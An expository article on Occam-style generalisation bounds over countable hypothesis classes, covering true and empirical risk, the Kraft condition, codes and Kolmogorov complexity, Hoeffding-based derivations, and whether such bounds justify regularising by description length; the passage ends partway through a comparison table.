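# Generalisation bounds from complexity penalties over discrete hypothesis classes, and the case for regularising by description length

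## True risk, training error and overfitting

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how often a prediction rule will go wrong on new data, given how often it went wrong on the data used to choose it. Such bounds belong to statistical learning theory, which grew out of work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971. One simple kind covers a learner that picks from a list of rules, each with a complexity score fixed in advance. The lower a rule's score, the tighter its guarantee. Practitioners have long trained models in a similar way, by minimising training errors plus a penalty on complexity, which is called regularisation. Because of this similarity, people often offer the bounds as a reason to regularise, but whether they are a good reason is disputed. The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, judges that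 nobody had yet spelled out a successful justification of this kind, and sets out to supply one.

*Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) introduces learning from labelled examples with a teacher who wants to predict from a student's homework average whether the student will pass the final exam. An *example* is a pair (x, y), here a homework average and an outcome. A *hypothesis* h is one fixed prediction rule, such as "anyone above 60 passes". The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules the learner may return, here all possible thresholds. The teacher has n examples from last year's students and must choose a threshold for next year's.

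A *loss* scores each prediction from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst outcome). The most common loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. Other losses treat some mistakes as worse than others. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm for a house worth 3,000,000 kroner, where a needless fire brigade call-out costs 2,000. Dividing both amounts by 3,000,000 gives a missed fire a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 1/1,500. The upper limit of 1 matters because if a rare mistake could have an arbitrarily large loss, no finite sample could rule out a very high average loss.

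Two averages of this loss run through everything that follows. The *true risk* is the expected loss on a new example:

R(h) = E[ loss(h(x), y) ]

The *empirical risk*, or training error, is the average loss on the n examples in hand:

R̂(h) = (1/n) × [ loss(h(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(h(xₙ), yₙ) ]

The learner can calculate the second and wants the first to be small.

To connect training error to true risk, the theory assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and that new examples come from the same distribution. Seldin gives an example that violates the second part, a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter. Sterkenburg cites one statistician who finds the assumption quite realistic in some situations and another who is more sceptical. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues,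 2026) compares a model that reads its whole written-out chain of reasoning with one that solves each subtask in a fresh context. Given enough data, the first model matched the second on test problems from the training source. On reasoning traces only modestly longer than those in training, the first model's accuracy collapsed, while the second stayed accurate. A bound that assumes a shared distribution could not have predicted this failure.

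### Picking a rule by its training error

If a rule h is fixed before looking at any data, the training examples are no different from new ones. The expected loss on each is R(h), so the average loss, which is the training error, is an unbiased estimate of R(h). It still fluctuates. For example, a rule with a true error rate of 20%, tried on 100 examples, will make between 16 and 24 mistakes about three times in four. But the training error is about as likely to be too low as too high, and the fluctuation shrinks as n grows.

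Training error can mislead when the learner uses the same examples to choose which rule to keep. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye by accident and be chosen.

Some arithmetic shows how fast this goes wrong. Let the labels be fair coin tosses, so that no rule can do better than a true risk of one half, and write down 1,000 rules by tossing a coin for every answer each rule gives. Any one rule has a chance of 1 in 1,024 of matching all the labels on 10 examples. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is

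1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 62%.

Abu-Mostafa uses the same calculation in lectures at Caltech, with 1,000 coins tossed ten times each. The chance that the best of the 1,000 rules makes at most one mistake is above 99.99%. A learner that keeps the rule with the lowest training error will therefore almost certainly measure an error of 0% or 10% for a rule that is no better than guessing.

*Overfitting* by selection occurs when a learner chooses a rule for its low training error, which then tends to underestimate the rule's true risk. Formally, the training examples are no longer interchangeable with new ones, because the learner might well have chosen a different rule if one of them had been replaced with a fresh draw.

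More data quickly reduces the chance that a rule fits perfectly by luck. Going from 10 examples to 20 raises the number of coin-toss rules needed for roughly the same chance of a perfect fit from about a thousand to about a million. Counting rules overstates the danger of overfitting when the rules are similar, since similar rules tend to fit the same samples by luck.

In the extreme case, the class is rich enough to fit any training sample. In Seldin's example, a university has 2n students, and a learner tries to predict from a student's number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The class contains every possible assignment of even and odd to student numbers, so for n randomly drawn students, some rule in it has zero training error. But the learner has seen at most half the students and can only guess about the others, so its expected error is at least a quarter.

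Held-out data protects against overfitting only as long as nobody uses it to choose between models. Suppose a researcher tunes one method, measures it on a test set, dislikes the result, trains a neural network instead, and adopts the network because it scores better on the same test set. The network's test score is now a biased estimate of its performance on new data.

### What "with high probability" covers

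A generalisation bound is a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is at most the training error plus some margin. The *confidence parameter* δ is the failure rate the user will tolerate, say 0.05.

The randomness in such a bound comes from the sample, which determines the training error. The true risk of a fixed rule is unknown but not random. Seldin therefore recommends reading the bound as a statement that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error will not fall below the true risk by more than the margin. This guarantee describes the procedure before the sample is drawn. Someone who drew a new sample every day and stated the bound each time would be wrong on at most a fraction δ of days in the long run, but could not tell from the data which days those were. Sterkenburg points out that applying the guarantee to a particular sample already drawn takes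 a further step of reasoning.

A bound that is very likely to hold for each rule separately may still be unlikely to hold for all rules at once. In the coin-toss example, the statement "this rule's true risk is at most its training error plus 0.49" is false for a given rule only when that rule gets all ten examples right, which happens less than once in a thousand samples. But the chance that it is false for at least one of the 1,000 rules is 62%, and in that case a learner that minimises training error will pick a rule for which it is false. A useful theorem therefore has to hold for every rule in the class simultaneously, so that it also holds for whichever one the learner picks.

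### Penalties in practice

Long before anyone trained large networks, people dealt with overfitting by making the learner pay for complexity. Instead of minimising the training error alone, it minimises

R̂(h) + α × penalty(h),

where the user sets α. At α = 0 only the fit counts, and as α grows the learner gives up more and more fit to bring the penalty down. The training error in this formula is usually a smooth stand-in for the error rate, because training needs something it can improve by small steps.

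The familiar case in neural networks is *weight decay*. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the penalty is half the sum of their squares. In the simplest training method, it shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trace the idea to Tikhonov's 1943 work on the stability of solutions to ill-posed problems, and from there to ridge regression in statistics. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, proved that in a linear network weight decay picks the smallest weights that solve the problem, which drops components that have no bearing on it. They also proved that a decay of the right size damps the effect of noise in the training targets.

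Early work on penalising network complexity also drew on description length. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990), in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, took the idea of such a penalty from it and tested the result on sunspots and currency exchange rates. In Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, a sender transmits a network's weights to a receiver, followed by the corrections that turn the network's outputs into the right answers. If the sender rounds the weights finely and encodes them with a fixed bell curve centred on zero, the message length for the weights is a constant plus a multiple of the sum of their squares. Minimising the length of the whole message is then ordinary weight decay. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, has since proved a tighter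 link between weight size and description length for networks that run the same layers in a loop and store their weights at fixed precision. The smallest sum of squared weights with which such a network can compute a function grows like K/log K, where K is the length of the shortest program for that function. Training may not find these smallest weights.

None of these arguments depends on a high-probability bound on true risk. The reasons people give for weight decay have also changed. D'Angelo and colleagues write that it is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". Their evidence includes image classifiers that finished training with the same value of the penalised objective but had different test errors, depending on the size of the training steps. This shows that the objective can't fully explain test error, which is a weaker claim. For language models, which typically see their training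 data about once, they find that weight decay mostly acts like a change in step size and keeps low-precision training stable. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, also study how it affects the course of training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, report that 0.1 has become a common default for language models, and that larger values produced models that learned better from later fine-tuning, sometimes even when they looked worse right after pretraining.

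So the practice does not depend on the theorem. The remaining question is what the theorem adds, and in particular whether anyone can derive the strength of the penalty from it. Hinton and van Camp thought it was usually better to estimate that strength on a validation set than to guess it.

### Why the class is discrete

The theorem covers hypothesis classes that are finite or *countable*, meaning that their rules can be written as a list, even an endless one. Pass marks in whole points from 0 to 100 make a finite class of 101 rules. The class of all computer programs is countable, since each program is a finite string of characters. Pass marks that can be any real number between 60 and 61 cannot be listed, so that class is uncountable. The proof needs a list because it adds up a small chance of failure for each rule. Other parts of the theory deal with uncountable classes.

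The restriction to countable classes matters very little for models that run on actual machines. A network with a billion weights at 16 bits each is a string of 16 billion bits, so there are at most 2^(16 billion) such networks for a given design. The class is still countable if it includes every size and every design that can be specified in finitely many symbols. Musat notes that hardware imposes fixed precision, and that researchers have trained language models whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1. In the theory of Yang and colleagues, a model stored at b bits per parameter has a description length proportional to b times the number of parameters, and a class with continuous parameters first needs a rounding or coding scheme. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) likewise uses a trained model's storage space as a limit on its complexity.

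A finite class can still be very large, however. A class of 2^(16 billion) networks can easily include rules that merely memorise their training data, as in the birthday example. The theorem applies because the class is discrete, but the bound it gives may not be useful.

### The claim

Suppose we assign each hypothesis h in a countable class a complexity score ℓ(h) in bits before seeing any data, and the scores satisfy the Kraft condition, which limits how many hypotheses can have low scores. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class has a true risk of at most its training error plus a term that grows with ℓ(h) and shrinks as the sample size n grows. The argument for regularisation is that a learner who wants a low true risk should pick the hypothesis that minimises this sum, which means training with a penalty on description length. The monograph *An Information-Theoretic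 Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) moves directly from the guarantee to that advice. Sterkenburg defends a related argument that anyone who wants guarantees of this type has to build some preference for simplicity over fit into the learning rule. The theorem is secure, but the step to the training objective is much less so, because the bound can be far above the true risk, and the hypothesis with the lowest bound need not have the lowest risk.

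## Complexity measures and the Kraft condition

The guarantee needs a score for every hypothesis, and very many kinds of score will do. Yang and colleagues define a *complexity measure* as any function ℓ that assigns each hypothesis h a number ℓ(h), zero or larger and possibly infinite, such that

Σ 2^(−ℓ(h)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all hypotheses. This inequality is the *Kraft condition*, and 2^(−ℓ(h)) is the *weight* of h, or its *prior* P(h). A rule with a score of 3 bits takes up 1/8 of the available total, and a rule with a score of 10 bits takes up 1/1,024, so only a few rules can have low scores. A rule with an infinite score has no weight, which in effect leaves it out of the class. To model a learner that sees only its current subtask, for instance, Yang and colleagues give an infinite score to every rule whose predictions depend on any other text.

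Simplicity does not appear in this definition. The link to descriptions comes from the theory of codes.

### Codes and Kraft's inequality

A *code* assigns each hypothesis a string of 0s and 1s, its codeword. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of four symbols A, B, C and D with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, which makes the code *prefix-free*. A reader can therefore split a stream into codewords even when there are no gaps between them. The stream 0111010110 can only be split into 0, 111, 0, 10, 110, which decodes to ADABC. With the codewords 10, 110, 1 and 0 instead, the stream 110 could be B, CA or CCD.

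Kraft's inequality states that the codeword lengths of any prefix-free code satisfy the Kraft condition. Sutherland (2024), in *Nonuniform Learning*, proves it with a process that tosses a fair coin repeatedly and writes down a 0 or a 1 after each toss. The process stops when the string so far is a codeword, or when no codeword begins with that string. It ends at a codeword s of length m exactly when the first m tosses spell out s, which has probability 2^(−m). It can't stop partway through s, because no shorter beginning of s is a codeword, and s is a codeword that starts with each of them. Each run ends at one codeword at most, so the probabilities for all the codewords add up to at most 1. For the code above, they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1.

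Conversely, for any whole-number lengths that satisfy the condition, there is a prefix-free code with those lengths. To build it, Bédard sorts the lengths from shortest to longest and, for each one, adds up the weights of all the lengths before it. He writes this total in binary to as many places as the length, and the digits after the point are the codeword. The lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 have totals of 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, which are 0.0, 0.10, 0.110 and 0.111 in binary and give the same four codewords as before. Each codeword corresponds to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits after the point begin with it. These intervals do not overlap, so no codeword can be the beginning of another, and they all fit because the weights add up to at most 1.

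Any probability distribution P over the hypotheses therefore yields a code, in which the codeword for h has length −log₂ P(h), rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up can only shrink the weights, so the condition still holds, and it adds less than one bit to any length. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) calls this construction a Shannon code. In Bédard's example, someone has to report the winner of a race among eight horses. Four of them win with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the other four with probability 1/64 each. Codewords of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6 bits average 2 bits per race, while codewords of equal length would need 3.

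Because of this correspondence, people use "prior" and "description length" almost interchangeably. The generalisation bound does not require whole numbers, so from here on a score can be a fraction of a bit. Seldin treats the weights as shares of the permitted failure probability δ, which the designer may divide among the hypotheses in any way that does not depend on the sample. The weights need not represent anyone's beliefs, and they can sum to less than one.

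### Why short descriptions are scarce

A hypothesis with a score of k bits or less has a weight of at least 2^(−k). If there were more than 2^k such hypotheses, their weights would add up to more than 1. So at most 2^k hypotheses can have a score of k bits or less, which Yang and colleagues call scarcity.

For example, suppose there are only 100 possible inputs, and a rule assigns yes or no to each. There are 2^100 such rules, and at most 2^50 of them, less than one in 10^15, can have a description of 50 bits or fewer. The designer of a code can choose which rules get the short descriptions, but this limit holds for every code.

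Only finitely many rules can have a score below any given number, so in an infinite class the scores must grow without limit and the designer can't give every rule the same score. This also lets us list all the rules with finite scores by taking those with a score of at most 1, then those with a score of at most 2, and so on. An uncountable class must therefore contain rules with infinite scores, which is another reason to keep to countable classes.

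### Scores that break the condition

Some natural scores fail the Kraft condition. Suppose every binary string stands for a different hypothesis, and the score is the length of the string. There are 2^m strings of length m, each with a weight of 2^(−m), so the weights at each length sum to 1, and the total over all lengths is infinite. Bédard recounts that Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of description length, ran into this problem when he tried to define the probability that a computer running random bits as its program would print a given string.

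Adding a constant to the score does not make the Kraft sum finite. If the score is the length plus one, the strings of each length still contribute 1/2 to the sum. But at most 2^k − 1 strings have a score of k or less, so scarcity holds for every k. The Kraft condition is therefore stricter than scarcity.

The trouble is that a bare string doesn't show where it ends. Bédard points out that a machine that can recognise the blank space after a program is in effect reading a third symbol besides 0 and 1. A self-delimiting code puts this information into the bits. The plainest version writes m zeros, then a 1, then the m bits of the string, for a total of 2m + 1 bits. The strings of length m now have a total weight of

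2^m × 2^(−2m−1) = 2^(−m−1),

and over all lengths these totals add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

This doubles the length of every description, which is wasteful. It is enough to write the number m in the self-delimiting way and then copy out the string, which takes

m + 2⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1

bits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A string of 1,000 bits then takes 1,019 bits instead of 2,001. Recent work on real models still looks for savings here. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, compute guarantees for language models that check whether the output of other models is safe. They replace the code for m that earlier work used, which has the length just given, with one that also shortens the statement of how long m is. For 1,000 bits this brings the total down to 1,016.

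If a score's weights have a finite sum Z, adding log₂ Z to every score divides each weight by Z, so the new weights sum to exactly 1 and satisfy the Kraft condition. For example, suppose we list the hypotheses in some order and give the i-th one a score of 2 log₂ i, and so a weight of 1/i². These weights sum to π²/6, or about 1.64, so we need to add about 0.72 bits to every score. If Z is less than 1, log₂ Z is negative and every score decreases.

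A score of log₂ i cannot satisfy the Kraft condition, even with a constant added, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Seldin's alternative is a weight of 1/(i(i+1)), which sums to 1 and is "almost as flat as it can get" for an infinite list. Under this weighting the thousandth hypothesis has a score of 19.9 bits, compared with 10.0 bits if the list stopped at a thousand and every hypothesis had the same weight.

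### A running example: binned classifiers

Nowak (2009), in *Errors Bounds in Countably Infinite Spaces*, assigns codes to a class of rules simple enough to follow through the whole argument. We can apply these rules to the teacher's homework averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A *binned classifier* divides this range into k equal bins and makes the same prediction, pass (1) or fail (0), for everyone in a bin. The class is infinite because k can be any positive whole number.

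Nowak's code states k first, as k − 1 ones followed by a zero, and then gives one bit for the label of each bin. Both parts take k bits, so

ℓ(h) = 2k.

The rule "60% or more passes" needs five bins with the labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. Its codeword is 11110 followed by 00011, which is 10 bits long. The first zero is in the fifth position, so the reader knows that there are five bins and that exactly five labels follow, and no end marker is needed.

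There are 2^k ways to label k bins, and each labelling has weight 2^(−2k), so together they have weight 2^(−k). Summing over k = 1, 2, 3, … gives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the Kraft condition holds with equality.

That sum counts some rules more than once. For example, "everyone passes" can be written as one bin labelled 1, two bins labelled 1, 1, and so on for every k. Nowak codes each rule with the fewest bins that can express it. Counting each distinct rule once, at its smallest k, reduces the sum to about 0.82. The repair with log₂ Z could then shorten every score by 0.28 bits, but the examples that follow use 2k for simplicity.

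### Codes for thresholds, trees and networks

For a finite class of M hypotheses, the simplest code gives every hypothesis the same score, log₂ M. For example, the 101 whole-number pass marks from 0 to 100 get about 6.7 bits each, or 7 bits if codewords must have whole lengths. Yang and colleagues note that making a class one million times larger adds only about 20 bits to every score.

A real-valued threshold first has to be rounded to a grid. With b bits there are 2^b grid points between 0 and 1, and each extra bit halves the rounding error. Ten bits place a threshold within about 1/2,000 of its original value. The guarantee then covers only the rounded rule, so the user has to either deploy that rule or separately check that the difference does no harm.

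Decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions, show how to combine a code for size with a code for content. Seldin counts 2^(2^d) binary trees of depth d, one for each way to label the 2^d endpoints. The code uses d + 1 bits for the depth and 2^d bits for the labels, so a tree of depth 3 has a score of 12 bits and a tree of depth 10 has a score of 1,035 bits, of which 1,024 are for labels. Weighting the depth by 1/((d+1)(d+2)) instead would reduce the bits for the larger tree's depth from 11 to about 7, a small saving compared with the 1,024 bits for its labels.

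Counting b bits per stored parameter gives every neural network of a given design the same complexity, whether it has learnt something useful or its weights are random. To improve on this measure, researchers look for models with fewer parameters or for patterns in the parameter values.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses both fixed-length and adaptive codes for the numbers in a small trainable add-on to a language model. Each number is rounded to one of a few levels. With eight levels, a fixed-length code takes 3 bits per number. An adaptive code gives shorter codewords to more common levels. If half the numbers fell on one level and the rest spread evenly over the other seven, the ideal average length would be about 2.4 bits. The description must also include the values of the levels, because they come from training.

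Lamb and colleagues show how much this kind of overhead can matter. They adapt Llama Guard 3, a safety model with 8 billion parameters in 32 layers, by training one number per layer. At 2 bits each, these numbers take 64 bits. Turning the rounded values back into usable ones requires a scale factor, and a separate 16-bit factor for each layer adds 512 bits. Using a single factor for all the layers reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

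The 8 billion underlying parameters add nothing to the description length. Lamb and colleagues count them as part of the decoder, the fixed machinery that turns a codeword into a model, and the decoder must not depend on the data used for the guarantee. An 80-bit description can therefore pick out a very capable model, because everything else in that model was fixed in advance. Choices made after seeing the data do add to the length. If a researcher tries ten configurations and keeps the best, the description needs 4 more bits to record which one it was.

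### The shortest program

A programming language can describe any rule that a computer can carry out. Sutherland suggests measuring a rule's complexity by the length of a compressed Python program that implements it. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(h) is the length of the *shortest* program for h in a fixed language. If the programs are self-delimiting, no complete program is the beginning of another, so Kraft's inequality applies and K is a valid complexity measure.

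No program can calculate K in general. Bédard proves this for strings of bits. Suppose a program could compute K(x) for every string x. A second program could then go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose complexity is above some number B. The second program needs a fixed number of bits c for its instructions, plus about 2 log₂ B + 1 bits to specify B. If c is 10,000 and B is 11,000, the whole program is about 10,027 bits long. But it would print a string that no program of 11,000 bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to hypotheses, because a table of a rule's predictions on finitely many inputs is also a string.

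In practice, computing the bound doesn't require the shortest program. Any self-delimiting description that the decoder can read is at least as long as the shortest one, and the bound grows with length, so using a longer description weakens the guarantee but doesn't invalidate it. Lamb and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of the shortest description, then substitute the length of the file they have.

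### Different languages, different lengths

The length of a description depends on the language. A language can combine Nowak's code for binned classifiers with the 7-bit code for pass marks in whole points by adding one bit at the start of each codeword to show which code follows. Each rule can then use the shorter of the two.

| Rule | Binned code | Pass-mark code | Combined code |
|---|---|---|---|
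| 50% or more passes | 4 bits | 7 bits | 5 bits |
| 60% or more passes | 10 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits |
| 61% or more passes | 200 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits |
| Fail and pass alternate every 10 points | 20 bits | infinite | 21 bits |

In the binned code, a pass mark of 61% needs a hundred bins, so it counts as ten times as complex as a rule that fails and passes students in alternate bands. The pass-mark code gives every pass mark the same complexity but cannot describe the alternating rule. The combined code's description of any rule is at most one bit longer than the shorter of the descriptions in the other two codes.

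The *invariance theorem* extends this to general programming languages. Let A be a universal language, one in which it is possible to write an interpreter for any other language. Given a description of h in a language B, put an interpreter for B in front of it, and the result is a description of h in A. So

K_A(h) ≤ K_B(h) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter, which depends on A and B but not on h. If B is universal too, the same argument works in the other direction, and the two complexities differ by at most a constant for every hypothesis at once. Bédard gives the constant explicitly for a universal machine that identifies other machines by number. It is twice the number of bits in the other machine's number, plus one. The theorem usually concerns strings, but *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (2021) has a version for functions, which is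 the one a learner needs.

How reassuring this is depends on the size of c. Kolmogorov, in a remark quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), supposed that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Even a few hundred bits is more than any finite score in the table. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large, so it matters a great deal for short strings. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how any universal language can be modified so that one very short program prints a string of one's choice. The new language is still universal and the invariance theorem still holds, but the chosen string is now one of the simplest.

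For neural networks, Yang and colleagues compare description languages by a ratio instead of a difference. One language dominates another with factor C if its descriptions are never more than C times as long as the other's. If description length is the number of stored parameters, a general design dominates a specialised one when it can imitate every specialised network with at most C times as many parameters. They prove that a language model that reads its whole chain of reasoning can imitate one that sees only the current subtask, with a constant-factor increase in parameters.

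### What the definition leaves open

The Kraft condition does not require short descriptions to go to rules that people would find simple. Swapping the scores of two hypotheses leaves the sum unchanged, so the result is another valid complexity measure. In the binned class, "everyone passes" has a score of 2 bits. One swap gives that score to a rule with a thousand bins and labels chosen by tossing a coin, and gives "everyone passes" 2,000 bits. The theorem in the next section holds for both measures. Whether a short description in some chosen language amounts to simplicity in any deeper sense is a philosophical question that the mathematics of codes does not settle.

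The designer does have to choose the scores before seeing the data. Sutherland compares this to code golf, a contest to write the shortest program for a task. Its main website bars, by default, any language written after the contest began, since a contestant could otherwise invent a language in which a single character solves the task. Similarly, a learner who chose the code after seeing the labels could give a one-bit codeword to a rule that had memorised them.

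## Deriving the bound on true risk

Assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the n examples are independent draws from one distribution. Once the designer has fixed the scores, the proof first bounds the probability that a single rule's true risk exceeds its average loss on the examples by more than a given margin. It then assigns each rule its own allowed probability of failure, adds these probabilities over all the rules, and solves for the margin.

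### One rule on its own

Take a single hypothesis h, picked without looking at the sample. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that its training error falls below its true risk by a margin ε or more:

Pr[ R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ ε ] ≤ e^(−2nε²).

With 1,000 examples, a shortfall of 5 percentage points has a probability of at most 0.7%, and a shortfall of 10 points at most about two in a billion.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives a proof for error rates that extends easily to any loss between 0 and 1. Write p for the true risk R(h), and let q be some value below p. For any s > 0, the training error is at most q exactly when e^(−snR̂(h)) is at least e^(−snq). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity reaches a given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level, so

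Pr[ R̂(h) ≤ q ] ≤ e^(snq) × E[ e^(−snR̂(h)) ].

The exponent nR̂(h) is the sum of the n losses, so the expression inside the mean is a product with one factor per example. The examples are independent, which makes the mean of this product equal to the product of the means. The curve e^(−sx) lies below the straight line that joins its values at x = 0 and x = 1, so each factor has a mean of at most 1 − p + p·e^(−s). This gives

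Pr[ R̂(h) ≤ q ] ≤ [ e^(sq) × (1 − p + p·e^(−s)) ]ⁿ.

The inequality holds for every s, and the right-hand side is smallest when e^s = p(1−q) / (q(1−p)). At that value it becomes

Pr[ R̂(h) ≤ q ] ≤ e^(−n·kl(q‖p)), where kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

The quantity kl(q‖p) is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. It is zero when q = p and grows as q and p move apart.

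To get Hoeffding's inequality from this, we compare kl(q‖p) with 2(p−q)² as functions of q. Both functions and their first derivatives are zero at q = p. The second derivative of kl(q‖p) is 1/(q(1−q)), which is at least 4, and the second derivative of 2(p−q)² is 4. So kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p−q)² everywhere, and setting q = p − ε completes the proof.

### Every rule at once

A learner can choose any rule in the class, so the guarantee has to cover all of them. Giving every rule the same margin would fail in an infinite class, because adding the same small failure probability infinitely many times gives an unbounded total. The scores avoid this by giving each rule h a failure allowance of δ × 2^(−ℓ(h)). With δ = 0.05, the bound for a 4-bit rule may fail on about 0.3% of samples, and the bound for a 16-bit rule on fewer than one in a million.

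Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality equal to this allowance, and calling the margin ε(h), gives

e^(−2nε(h)²) = δ × 2^(−ℓ(h)).

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This *union bound* holds for an endless list of events and for events that overlap. So the probability that any rule at all has a true risk more than ε(h) above its training error is at most

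Σ δ × 2^(−ℓ(h)) = δ × Σ 2^(−ℓ(h)) ≤ δ,

where the last step is the Kraft condition. Rules with infinite scores have an infinite margin and can't fail.

Taking logarithms gives the margin. It is convenient to write A(h) = ℓ(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ), since this quantity appears in every version of the theorem. The factor ln 2, about 0.69, converts from the powers of 2 in the scores to the powers of e in Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h satisfies

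**R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ℓ(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).**

This is the *Occam bound*, and the square root is its complexity term. Quadrupling the data halves this term. Raising the confidence level increases it only a little, since cutting δ from 5% to 0.05% adds as much to A(h) as 6.6 extra bits of description.

If each of the 1,000 coin-toss rules from the first section gets the same score of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, the complexity term for 10 examples is 0.70. A rule that fits all ten labels therefore has a bound of 0.70 on its true risk. The bound holds, since the true risk is one half, but it is useless because guessing by coin toss also has a risk of one half.

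In the running example, a binned classifier with k bins has a score of 2k bits. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the complexity terms are:

| Bins | Score | A(h) | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 bits | 5.8 | 0.054 |
| 8 | 16 bits | 14.1 | 0.084 |
| 64 | 128 bits | 91.7 | 0.214 |

A 64-bin rule with a training error of 10% thus has a true risk of at most 31.4%. Someone who had chosen 64 bins in advance would need only 64 bits for the labels, and the term would be 0.154. Nowak points out that the two bounds never differ by more than a factor of √2, so choosing the number of bins after seeing the data loosens the bound only modestly.

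### It does not matter how the learner found the rule

Whether the guarantee holds depends only on the sample, and it covers all rules at once, so it does not matter how the learner chooses among them. The teacher can search through every binned classifier, copy one from a colleague or draw one by eye on a chart of last year's results, and the bound still applies. Comparing the bounds of an 8-bin and a 64-bin rule and keeping the lower one requires no further correction. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, notes that the guarantee also holds when the learner can search only part of the class and stops at a rule that is not the best one.

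The theorem also does not assume any connection between the scores and how the world works. If a designer gives low scores to rules that fit badly, the bound will be loose but still valid. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* points out that the prior in the bound can even differ from any preference that guided the training.

Langford describes the procedure as an exchange between a learner and a verifier. The learner commits to a prior, the verifier draws the examples, the learner picks a rule, and the verifier computes the bound. To show how reusing training examples loosens the bound, Langford takes a rule that always predicts "no rain" and was wrong on 38 of 100 days. If the 100 days are fresh test data, a two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.1 puts the true risk between 26% and 50%. If they are training data, and the rule had a prior weight of 0.1 (a score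 of 3.3 bits), the interval widens to between 22% and 54%.

### Sharper forms when the training error is low

The square root is wasteful for rules that make few mistakes. Suppose h makes none at all on the sample. The chance that a rule with true risk p gets n independent examples right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np). If p is greater than A(h)/n, this chance is less than e^(−A(h)), and e^(−A(h)) is exactly the allowance δ × 2^(−ℓ(h)). Adding up the allowances as before shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule with zero training error satisfies

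R(h) ≤ (ℓ(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

This is called the *realisable* bound because it assumes that some rule in the class makes no errors, so there is always a consistent rule to find. The bound is 0.006, 0.014 and 0.092 for 2, 8 and 64 bins. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1% for an 8-bin rule takes about 1,400 examples, whereas bringing the square-root term down to 0.01 takes about 70,000.

Kearns and Vazirani, in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, apply this bound to a learner that does not look for short rules. The inputs are lists of yes-or-no features, and the correct rule is a conjunction, such as "feature 3 is true and feature 7 is false". The learner starts with the conjunction of every possible condition and removes each condition that some positive example violates. The remaining conjunction is consistent with the whole sample. Each feature can appear as true, appear as false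 or be absent, so 20 features allow 3^20 conjunctions, each of which takes about 32 bits to encode. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the conjunction the learner returns has a true risk of at most 2.5%.

For rules that make a few mistakes, we can stop the proof of Hoeffding's inequality one step early and keep the KL divergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule whose training error is below its true risk satisfies

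kl( R̂(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ (ℓ(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The bound on R(h) is the largest value that satisfies this inequality, which a computer finds in an instant. If the loss is simply right or wrong, we can do better still, because the number of errors then follows a binomial distribution and no approximation is necessary. Langford's version of the Occam bound is the largest true risk at which the chance of seeing so few errors is still at least δ × 2^(−ℓ(h)). For an 8-bin classifier and 1,000 examples, the three forms compare as follows:

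| Training error | Square root | KL | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
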